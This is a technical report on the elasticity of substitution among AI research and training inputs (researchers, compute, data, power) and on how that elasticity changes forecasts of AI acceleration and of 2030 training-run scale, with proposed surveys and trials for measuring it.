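A low σ between researchers and near-frontier experiments is also consistent with the test, because the number of these experiments has not grown nearly as much as compute. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. It argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were a bottleneck, and that it has not. But this argument relies on the worldwide number of experiments,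 and a laboratory with a fast-growing budget could have kept its own number steady. Settling this would require yearly figures on each company's research compute, which Whitfill and Wu lacked.

Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. It expects compute to limit such an acceleration mainly in its later stages.

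### When better algorithms help both inputs

A CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an acceleration depends on how today's discoveries affect tomorrow's research. Whitfill and Wu therefore put their CES function inside a model of growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labour, and F is the CES function. θ is a constant, φ measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of those systems.

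Whitfill and Wu show that, with K fixed, growth accelerates without limit if φ + λ > 1 when σ is above 1. When σ is 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share in this condition. When σ is below 1, F has an upper limit, so growth accelerates only if φ > 1. They consider φ > 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce the same acceleration without AI.

This result depends on the assumption that better algorithms multiply researchers and leave experiments as expensive as before. But an algorithm that needs half the compute to train a model of a given quality also halves the cost of an experiment on that model. A more general version gives each input its own exponent, κ for compute and δ for labour, with K and L now standing for the fixed stocks of chips that run experiments and AI researchers:

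$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi}\,F\!\left(A^{\kappa}K,\;A^{\delta}L\right)^{\lambda}$$

If σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly limits growth, and growth accelerates when φ + λ min(κ, δ) > 1. Whitfill and Wu's model is the case κ = 0 and δ = 1. If κ and δ are both 1, A can be taken outside F and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 for any σ. Complementarity then limits how much extra labour can add at any moment, but does not by itself prevent growth from accelerating.

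One response is to drop the CES function and use a power function, as in the growth models that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi}\left(A^{\kappa}K\right)^{a}\left(A^{\delta}L\right)^{b}$$

With K and L fixed, growth accelerates if φ + aκ + bδ > 1, that is, if ideas raise the productivity of chips and AI researchers faster than new ideas become harder to find. The condition does not depend on σ. This form also suits an industry whose input ratio has changed by many orders of magnitude, since it sets no limit on how much increasing one input alone can raise output.

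The power function assumes that σ = 1, however, because for fixed A it is a Cobb-Douglas function. A reader who thinks that compute is a hard limit will reject this assumption, but can replace the power function with a CES function in the growth equation and keep κ and δ. The new parameters are also no easier to measure than σ. No other industry has had a product that does its own research, so there is no historical estimate of δ. The value of κ depends on whether only near-frontier experiments teach researchers anything useful, which is also the issue that separates Whitfill and Wu's two specifications. If so, more efficient algorithms do not increase the number of useful experiments as long as the frontier model keeps growing to use the same share of compute. A laboratory could stop enlarging its models and run more experiments at a fixed scale, but nobody knows how long that would keep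 producing useful discoveries.

The inputs are also becoming harder to separate. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025, and they checked their results without 2024 because the assumption was doubtful for that year. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Some research compute now does work that researchers used to do, so a regression with all research compute as one input and staff as the other would mix substitution between people and AI with substitution between people and experiments.

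Recent models still make different assumptions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines research tasks with a σ between 0 and 1, assigns people a share of the tasks that shrinks as the technology improves, and leaves a full account of compute's other uses to later work. Cunningham and colleagues do not choose a function for how people, AI systems and experiments combine because, they argue, nobody yet understands how human and AI researchers differ.

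Their paper, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier estimates of σ between labour and experimental compute "inconclusive". It cites the quality of the data and uncertainty about whether larger training runs require more compute for experiments.

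## Surveys and trials that could measure the elasticity at the frontier

Whitfill and Wu had to guess each company's research compute, and the prices they used moved together with technology. An AI company can avoid both problems because it knows its own inputs and can vary them deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways a company could measure the elasticity, from most to least expensive. It could randomly assign its teams different amounts of research labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. It could run the same trial with AI agents in place of people. Or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

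### Calculating σ from a manager's answers

The manager estimates progress with twice the researchers (g_L), twice the compute (g_K) and twice both (g_B), each as a multiple of current progress. Under constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles progress, so g_B = 2. If σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas function gives g_K = 2^π and g_L = 2^(1−π), where π is compute's share, so g_K × g_L = 2. If the manager's estimates give a smaller product, σ is below 1, and if they give a larger one, σ is above 1.

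The normalised CES function then gives the value of σ. Doubling one input at a time gives

$$g_K^{\rho} = \pi 2^{\rho} + (1-\pi), \qquad g_L^{\rho} = \pi + (1-\pi)2^{\rho}$$

and adding the two equations removes π:

$$g_L^{\rho} + g_K^{\rho} = 1 + 2^{\rho}$$

Any pair of answers satisfies this equation at ρ = 0, so σ has to be calculated from the other solution. Suppose a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from twice the researchers and 1.4 times from twice the compute. The product of these answers is 1.82, which is less than 2, so σ is below 1. The equation holds at ρ ≈ −0.80, where both sides equal 1.57, which gives a σ of 0.55.

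The table shows how far σ moves when one answer changes.

| Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.46 |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.12 |

A change of 0.1 in one answer moves σ by 0.1 to 0.3, and few managers could say whether twice the staff would bring 1.3 or 1.4 times the progress. The last three rows drop the assumption of constant returns. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so a manager may well expect doubling every input to bring less than twice the progress. If progress is the CES function raised to a power λ, then g_B = 2^λ, and the equation works once the two single gains are raised to the power 1/λ. The product of the original single gains should then be compared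 with g_B instead of 2. If a manager answers the last question with 1.8 instead of 2, the estimate for researchers and compute changes from clear complements to weak substitutes.

The answers also imply a value for π, which can be checked against what companies spend. Compute's share is 55% in the first row, while Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of what frontier laboratories spend on compute and researchers together. If a company's accounts differ a lot from its managers' answers, either the managers are wrong or the company can't hire and buy as it would like.

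Questions about much larger changes distinguish better between values of σ. With the answers in the first row, ten times the researchers would give 1.8 times the progress. A Cobb-Douglas function that also gives 1.3 times the progress for twice the researchers would give 2.4 times for ten times the researchers. But no manager has experienced a tenfold increase in staff overnight, so the answers would be guesses.

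Managers may also share a bias, which averaging does not remove. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes an earlier METR trial in which open-source programmers thought AI tools had sped them up by about 20%, when the tools had slowed them down by about 20%. That error is several times larger than the differences in the table.

A survey of managers should ask about the value of the work rather than its speed, because twice the staff might run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team. The question to managers should also say how long the company has to adjust and whether the final training run stays the same size, because the size of that run determines how many near-frontier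 experiments the extra compute allows.

### Trials with people and with agents

A randomised trial replaces the manager's guess with a measurement. The simplest version has four groups of teams: one with the usual resources, one with twice the people, one with twice the compute and one with both. Progress could be measured by how much each team reduces the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The same arithmetic then gives σ.

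The effect is hard to measure because it is small. If the first row of the table is right, doubling both inputs gives only 10% more progress than the product of the gains from doubling each one alone. Suppose that teams with identical resources typically differ in progress by a factor of 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms). A company would then need about 450 teams in each group to detect a 10% gap at two standard errors. If the well-supplied groups instead get ten times as much as the others, the gap grows to a factor of 2.5, and about five teams per group are enough. A trial should therefore use very unequal budgets, and some of the range can come from giving teams less than usual.

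It is easy to vary a team's compute tenfold but hard to vary its size that much, because a team of five can't absorb 45 newcomers in a month. Ho and Whitfill propose varying only compute, by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much they still discover. This measures the elasticity of progress with respect to compute, and also σ if the budgets cover a wide enough range to show curvature. They also want tests of whether methods found in small runs work in large ones, because if so, researchers can replace large experiments with small ones. They point out that only a company with enough chips for a frontier run can test this at the frontier.

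With AI agents, a laboratory can vary labour as widely as its budget allows, start every team from the same copy of the code and repeat the trial hundreds of times. Such a trial would measure the σ between agents and experiments, which could differ from the σ between people and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found AI systems weak at both choosing research questions and carrying out the research. Agents also run on the same chips as the experiments, so the laboratory must record the two uses of compute separately.

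In trials that compare people with and without agents, participants may also avoid working without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers now refuse to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR's trial therefore misses the people and tasks that AI helps most. A company can solve the problem of who takes part by assigning its employees to groups, but it would also have to fix the list of tasks before making the assignments.

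### What researchers say about compute shortages

Existing surveys mostly cover academics and describe their shortage of computing, but not what they would do with more. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that 66% of surveyed scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. Both sets of figures seem to come from one survey by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues of 50 researchers at 35 institutions.

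A larger survey is more informative about how researchers adapt. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers and collected data on several thousand other papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and the median project in the survey had four contributors and took 123 days. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs each year from 2022 to 2024, while the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year.

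The survey data can't distinguish a high σ from a low σ combined with a change of research topic. Academics kept publishing with very few chips, as they might if substitution were easy, but they chose questions that four GPUs can answer, and only studies of pre-training used significantly more. A researcher who gives up on a project for lack of compute produces no paper from it.

Some interviews have asked the counterfactual question, but only about labour. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers estimated how much faster a past project would have gone with the company's normal compute and abundant AI workers, each 30 times faster than a person. Their answers approximate the stuck-input limit, with compute as the stuck input. An estimated threefold speedup would imply a σ of 0.73 if compute's share is two thirds, and 0.61 if it is half, so interviewers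 should also ask the question about compute. Forecasters already rely on such questions. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, drew mainly on surveys about hypothetical scenarios to estimate that AI systems as skilled as the best human researchers, but faster and more numerous, would speed up algorithmic progress 25-fold.

### A trial on the training run itself

A test of substitution between chips and power measures output in raw FLOP and takes hours. A laboratory could cap the power drawn by a block of a few thousand chips, measured at the electricity meter so that cooling and networking count too. It would then train the same model with different numbers of chips switched on, setting chip speed each time to use the whole power budget. The useful range runs from full power per chip down to about half. Testing four or five settings would show whether σ stays constant over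 that range.

A trial that measures the elasticity between data and compute has to use model quality as its output, and the most useful runs are those where the isoquants from existing scaling laws differ. Two runs could decide between the refitted Chinchilla formula and the coupled one. The first would use the ideal mix of data and compute. The second would use a third as much data, seen once, and 2.1 times as much compute, which is what the Chinchilla formula requires to match the first run's quality. At a tenth of frontier scale, the two runs together would use 31% as much compute as a frontier run.

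Algorithmic progress can bias any of these comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If a laboratory ran the low-data arm in January and the high-data arm in July, progress at the frontier rate would multiply the apparent benefit of data by 1.6. Running the arms at the same time, with the same code and chips, removes most of this error.

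Freezing the methods completely would create the opposite error, because developers designed them for today's input mix. A developer with little data would substitute by choosing different settings and perhaps a different optimizer. METR (2025) faced a similar problem when it defined growth in effective compute. It asks how much more compute a team would need to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. A trial could likewise give every arm the same list of known methods and three months to adapt them. Improvement common to both the arm with scarce data and the arm with plenty would be progress, and any additional improvement in the arm with scarce data would be the extra substitution that time makes possible.

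### What developers pay to get inputs sooner

Economists could use prices to estimate σ for decisions that no laboratory will randomise, such as the size of a data centre. Under a CES function, the value of one more megawatt relative to one more chip is proportional to the ratio of chips to megawatts, raised to the exponent 1/σ. If a shortage leaves a developer with 20% more chips per megawatt than it planned, the price it should be willing to pay for power relative to chips is 1.2 times the usual level if σ = 1, 1.4 times if σ = 0.5 and 3.4 times if σ = 0.15. An economist who knew the changes in both the ratio and the relative price could solve for σ.

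Researchers could estimate the premium from what developers pay for an earlier grid connection, on-site turbines or a finished building with power. Part of what they pay reflects the value of training a model before competitors do, which is unrelated to substitution. Comparing these payments with what the same developers pay for earlier delivery of chips would remove much of this value from the estimate, since both include it. The best evidence would come from delays that developers did not cause, such as a utility postponing connection dates for a whole region.

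Waiting times also depend on scale. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a laboratory that rents less than $30 million of compute has almost no wait, while new data centres and chip factories take years. The amounts small developers pay for speed would therefore be weak evidence about the frontier.

Data has prices too, but they are hard to use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented 78 deals for AI training data and found that most of the market remains private. The publisher HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title. Training a 70-billion-parameter model once on a book's roughly 130,000 tokens takes about eight cents of chip time, at $2 per chip-hour. Nobody would pay $5,000 for token count alone, so the price must reflect quality, legal rights or both. A buyer can also reuse a licensed text in every later model, so its cost can't be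 assigned to a single run.

### Conclusions that hardly depend on σ

Some questions can be answered without a precise σ. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive model, applies a CES function to a researcher's day, with coding and all other work as the inputs, so its σ is the elasticity of substitution between those two activities, not between researchers and compute. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In an accompanying note, Kwa asks how much more research each of them produces as a result.

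Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 50%, and let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Assume that AI does not speed up the other work. Researcher uplift U and code output M are then

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

When code output rises eightfold (M = 8), U stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. At σ = 0.5, researchers move time away from coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code requires about a 23-fold speed-up per hour. At σ = 2, they spend more time coding, and a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough. U varies little because a lower σ requires a larger speed-up but also reduces the benefit of that speed-up.

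The two effects cancel almost exactly, but only because 8 is close to e², or 7.4. For a 50-fold increase in code, raising σ by 0.1 would raise U by about 9% near σ = 1. The other assumptions matter more. U is 1.9 if β is 30% instead of 50%, and 4.3 if β is 70%. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as human code for the same purpose, Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of about 2. Kwa presents all this as a personal view that others at METR disagree with.

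The same data also put a lower bound on σ. Under fixed proportions, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their code, so an eightfold rise rules out σ = 0. At σ = 0.3, they would now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Anthropic could narrow the range by asking its staff what share of their time they now spend coding. The model implies 17% if σ is 0.5, 50% if it is 1 and 83% if it is 2.

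Research also needs compute, so its speedup depends on σ between labour and compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which research speed is labour uplift to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a labour uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast. With the same shares and σ = 0.55, research is 1.6 times as fast.

### What laboratories would have to disclose

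Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, along with spending on experimental compute by area of research. They also ask for total research spending with a price index, spending on data, and the training compute of models released since 2024. They found no public data on how much inference compute companies use for their own research.

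Estimating σ for the training run requires different data. A company would have to report how many chips it had installed and how many were running, the power measured at the meter, any limits on chip speed, the number of unique tokens, and how many times the model was trained on them. For planned sites, it would also have to report when it ordered power and chips and when they arrived.

Companies could publish most of this without revealing their totals. σ depends on proportional changes, so an index that starts at 100 in 2024 would be enough for a regression, provided that the definitions stay the same from year to year. Definitions are a problem even in academic work. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' answers to the survey, and 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some of the difference came from experiments left out of the paper.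 Only about 17% of all the papers gave a number of GPUs, although conferences that required such details tended to get them more often.

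## How the projected 2030 training scale changes with the elasticity

In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1's, would be feasible by 2030. The forecast is the lowest of four ceilings, set by power, chips, data and latency, which makes it a fixed-proportions calculation. Putting the same ceilings into a CES function shows how much the forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, although the ceilings already assume some substitution.

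### How each supply becomes a ceiling

The power ceiling depends on how much American data-centre capacity is left for AI. Total capacity was about 40 GW in 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to grow 15% a year, to about 90 GW by 2030. In this projection, non-AI uses grow from 37 to 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company gets a third of that and puts 80% of its share into one run, the run has about 8 GW.

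By 2030, one H100 of computing power should need about 425 watts, a quarter of the 2024 figure. An H100 has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, and training achieves about 40% of that. At that rate, 8 GW running for six months would give 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 30 GW for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, so small changes in the growth rate of total capacity change it a lot. If total capacity grew by 12% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 20 GW, and at 18% it would get about 50 GW.

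Epoch AI assumes that chip production grows by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that new chips are 44% faster each year. One run could then use the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Those chips would perform 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the chip ceiling, in about 130 days. Running them all at full speed would take more than 40 GW, five times what the power estimate allows.

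At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the training compute in FLOP that a dataset supports is 0.3 times the square of its token count, so the 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web support 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video add roughly 400 trillion tokens, if an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. After allowing for quality and repetition, Epoch AI estimates that the 2030 stock will be 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the token count, that 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of about 2,500-fold in FLOP.

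The latency ceiling depends on the number of layers in the model and the number of batches. In the simplest case, a model with 700 trillion parameters has about 900 layers and needs at least 0.11 seconds per batch. Its 230 million batches of 60 million tokens then take a little over nine months, for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower links between servers lower this ceiling, and larger batches raise it.

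| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Range, FLOP | Central value, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | two to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 1.7 × 10³¹ |

The central values for data and latency are geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, not its own estimates.

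The lowest of the four central values is the power ceiling, 2 × 10²⁹. This is a little too high as a projection, because chips or data could turn out worse than expected and set the limit instead. If the ceilings are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), with Epoch AI's ranges as 80% intervals, the median of the lowest ceiling is about 1 × 10²⁹, half the headline figure, with no change in σ. Chips and power probably rise and fall together, which would make the reduction somewhat smaller.

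### Substitution that the forecast already contains

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that chips and power are used in fixed proportions but allows other substitutions, such as longer training runs. If 2030 runs lasted 72 days, like Llama 3.1's, 8 GW would give about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10²⁹. The forecast also allows developers to pool power from several sites and train on the same text more than once. However, Epoch AI found that a developer limited by the latency wall would reduce the loss only slightly by training a larger model on fewer tokens.

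Epoch AI's simulation assumes a correlation of −0.7 between the length of training runs and the rate of chip improvement, since developers have less reason to hurry when better hardware is slow to arrive. It also links run length to growth in power capacity and chip production, because it expects developers short of either to train for longer.

If developers respond to slow growth in power with longer training runs, as Epoch AI describes, run length and growth in power should be negatively correlated. The published correlations of run length with growth in power and chips are both +0.5, which pairs long runs with fast growth. If the simulation uses these signs, it makes good outcomes better and bad ones worse, so the ranges for power and chips are wider than they would be if developers responded that way.

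### The same ceilings in a CES function

In the normalised CES, each input enters as a multiple of what the reference run used. The largest run in 2024 was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a power ceiling of 2 × 10²⁹ counts as 4,000 times the reference. Writing C_i for the ceiling of input i and Y₀ for the reference run gives

$$Y = Y_0\left[\sum_i \pi_i\left(\frac{C_i}{Y_0}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = \left[\sum_i \pi_i\, C_i^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

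The reference run cancels out of the calculation, leaving an average of the ceilings, so starting from a larger or more recent run changes the result only if the shares change.

The figures in the next table were calculated for this report from Epoch AI's ceilings, with equal shares. The table converts the gains into time using the growth rate that Epoch AI (2026) gives for frontier language models, which is fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling about every five months.

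| σ | Four inputs, 10²⁹ FLOP | Months of growth gained | Power and chips only, 10²⁹ FLOP | Months of growth gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 12.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 18 | 16.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Switching from fixed proportions to Cobb-Douglas makes the projected 2030 training run nine times larger when the model includes all four inputs (power, chips, data and latency), but only twice as large when it includes just power and chips. Most of the apparent effect of the elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore comes from including data and latency.

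The projection also depends on the input shares. Epoch AI estimated that building gas plants for H100s and buying their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, which gives power a 17% share of the total. With power and chips as the only inputs and σ = 0.5, a 17% power share gives 5.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a 10% share gives 6.7 × 10²⁹, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁹ for equal shares. Here the developer has only a fifth of the power its chips need, and a small power share understates the effect of a shortage that severe.

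### Where the CES result breaks down

No run can exceed 9 × 10²⁹ raw FLOP, because that is all the chips could do even with unlimited power. The four-input results for σ = 0.7 and σ = 1 are above this limit, so they can't describe raw FLOP.

The smaller results have a similar problem. A run of 6.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with only enough power for 2 × 10²⁹ would need three times as much work from each watt as Epoch AI already expects. Slowing the spare chips would get only about 20% more work from each watt, or about 2% if the rest of the data centre kept drawing the same power. Spare chips therefore raise a power-limited run from 2.0 × 10²⁹ to between 2.05 and 2.4 × 10²⁹, an increase equal to between one and six weeks of growth in training compute.

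Surplus data doesn't support interpreting the larger results as model quality rather than training scale. A developer with power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would leave any data beyond the compute-optimal mix unused. The CES function still includes this surplus because it treats the reference run as having used everything available. In 2024 the text on the web would already have supported a run 1,600 times larger than the largest one, and that unused stock is treated as growth in an input.

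The error becomes obvious with a fifth input that will never be scarce, such as enough cooling water for a run of 10³⁵ FLOP. Giving it the same share as the other four inputs raises the Cobb-Douglas result from 1.8 × 10³⁰ to 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, but raises the result at σ = 0.5 by only a quarter.

Measuring growth in the data stock itself, instead of growth from what the reference run used, makes the projection too low. The run that the data could support grows only 43-fold from the 2024 web to the 2030 midpoint. Under fixed proportions, the 2030 run would be 43 times 5 × 10²⁵, or about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundredth of Epoch AI's forecast. The normalised function requires a reference run in which every input was scarce enough to have a positive marginal cost. Chips and power met that condition in 2024, but public text and latency did not.

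When data is scarce, substitution helps a lot. Suppose the data stock is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, enough for 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and power allows 2 × 10²⁹. Under fixed proportions, the extra power does not help. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the developer trains a larger model than the data would normally justify, and the result matches a balanced run of 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The coupled formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI mentions this option in a note but sets it aside for simplicity. It estimates that a developer could go up to 3,000 times past the balanced size before the return to more compute fell to a tenth of what balanced scaling would give.

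### What has changed since 2024

Grok 4 is still the largest training run of known size, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from mid-2025, they would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed enough about newer models for anyone to estimate their training compute.

Newer forecasts put the 2030 run at about the same scale but assume shorter runs and more power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends to 10²⁹ FLOP and about 10 GW by 2030. At the efficiency assumed in 2024, 10 GW would supply that compute in 61 days. This fits the report's observation that frontier training times seem to have settled at around two months.

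A halt in the growth of run length would test how well chips can substitute for time. If training time grew 1.4-fold a year until 2027 and then stayed constant, a 2030 run would be 2.7 times smaller than on trend, unless developers made up the difference. Epoch AI notes that they could do so with more chips, by building clusters faster or by spreading training over several clusters.

The same question affects the power forecast in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which derives the growth of power demand from the growth of training compute, run length and energy efficiency. EPRI warns that these factors may not be independent, since a developer whose runs stop getting longer might either buy more chips and power or accept a smaller run. The forecast assumes that developers buy more chips and power, and it projects that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

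EPRI also expects American AI data centres to have more than 50 GW in 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. The 26% share that Epoch AI assumed for one run would then come to 13 GW instead of 8. But EPRI bases its figure on expected chip sales and spending and does not model whether utilities can deliver the electricity. The figure is therefore an estimate of demand and a poor guide to the most power developers can get.

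The 26% share is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the United States has half the world's total, as EPRI assumes, that equals 20% to 30% of American capacity, but it covers research and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expects this to continue in 2026. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, forecasts training systems of only 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW in 2029 to 2031.

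Single sites seem able to keep up with the growth in training compute for the next year or so. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, that is 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month at 16-bit precision. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run will take about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. The site could complete that run in six months, or three if 8-bit arithmetic doubled its speed.

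Chip supply is growing about as fast as the 2024 study assumed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, half of the roughly 4 million that EPRI counted worldwide in mid-2024.

A newer concern is that construction times could delay larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in spending on compute adds about a year between planning and use. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

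A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about $200 billion of hardware if it lasts three months, and about half that if it lasts six. A developer who wants the larger cluster in 2030 would have to commit to it between 2025 and 2028. The input ratio for 2030 is therefore already becoming fixed, which supports using a σ closer to the value for finished data centres.

Money may limit training scale more tightly than any physical input. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calls a $140 billion training system in 2028 borderline plausible and a $770 billion one in 2030 very unlikely, unless AI has become far more profitable by then. The 2028 system would support a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 3.5 months. Once budgets stop growing, runs grow only as chips improve, by about 1.4-fold a year. That gives 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, or 2 × 10²⁹ at the 8-bit precision used for Epoch AI's ceilings.

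The post also lowers the data ceiling. Models that use only some of their parameters on each token, like Reflection AI's Beam, do best with more tokens per active parameter, six times as many if 1 in 32 parameters is active. The post multiplies this by the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found suited Llama 3.1, which gives 240. Training compute is then 0.025 times the square of the number of tokens, a twelfth of the compute under Chinchilla scaling. Epoch AI noted this effect in 2024 and estimated the reduction at tenfold or more, but left it out of its ceilings.

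The post estimates that a sparse model of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, perhaps 100 trillion repeated 14 times, and that this much repetition probably would not work well. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues is more encouraging. It implies that 14 passes are worth 9.8 times the unique data, or 70% of the requirement. On the isoquants of the previous experiments, making up that shortfall requires 5% to 13% more compute. However, nobody has tested repetition at this scale, and repeated data supports large models less well than new data does.

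### The calculation with newer ceilings

The table below gives new ceilings for a run of 3.5 months at 8-bit precision. The power figure is based on 26% of EPRI's 50 GW. The chip figure is based on one run using 26% of installed chips, starting from EPRI's 4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and growing 2.3-fold a year, as *AI in 2030* projects. The data figure is the 2024 midpoint divided by 12.

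| Limit | Basis | Run size, 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $140 billion system in 2028, then better chips | 2.0 |
| Power | 13 GW | 2.2 |
| Data | sparse model, midpoint of range | 2.9 |
| Chips | 150 million H100-equivalents | 11 |

The effects of more power and shorter training runs roughly cancel, so the power ceiling is close to its 2024 value. With Epoch AI's original 8 GW, the ceiling would be 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, the faster of two historical rates that EPRI reports, 13 GW would allow 4.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

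A CES average of power, data and chips with equal shares gives 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at σ = 0, 3.4 × 10²⁹ at σ = 0.5 and 4.2 × 10²⁹ at σ = 1. This range equals less than five months of growth in training compute, compared with 16 months for the 2024 ceilings. It is narrower because two of the three ceilings now lie close together, so the choice of σ has less effect on the average. The average leaves out money because a budget pays for all the inputs and can't replace any of them. If the $140 billion estimate is right, the budget limits the run to 2.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP at any σ.

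A single σ is still wrong for these inputs, so the next calculation uses the nested function, with chips and power in the first stage. For a whole data centre near full power, σ between chips and power is about 0.15. A CES function with that value and a 29% share for power gives 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But σ falls towards zero as the chips slow down. The clock-speed model includes that fall and gives 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is more credible here because the developer has five times as many chips as it can power.

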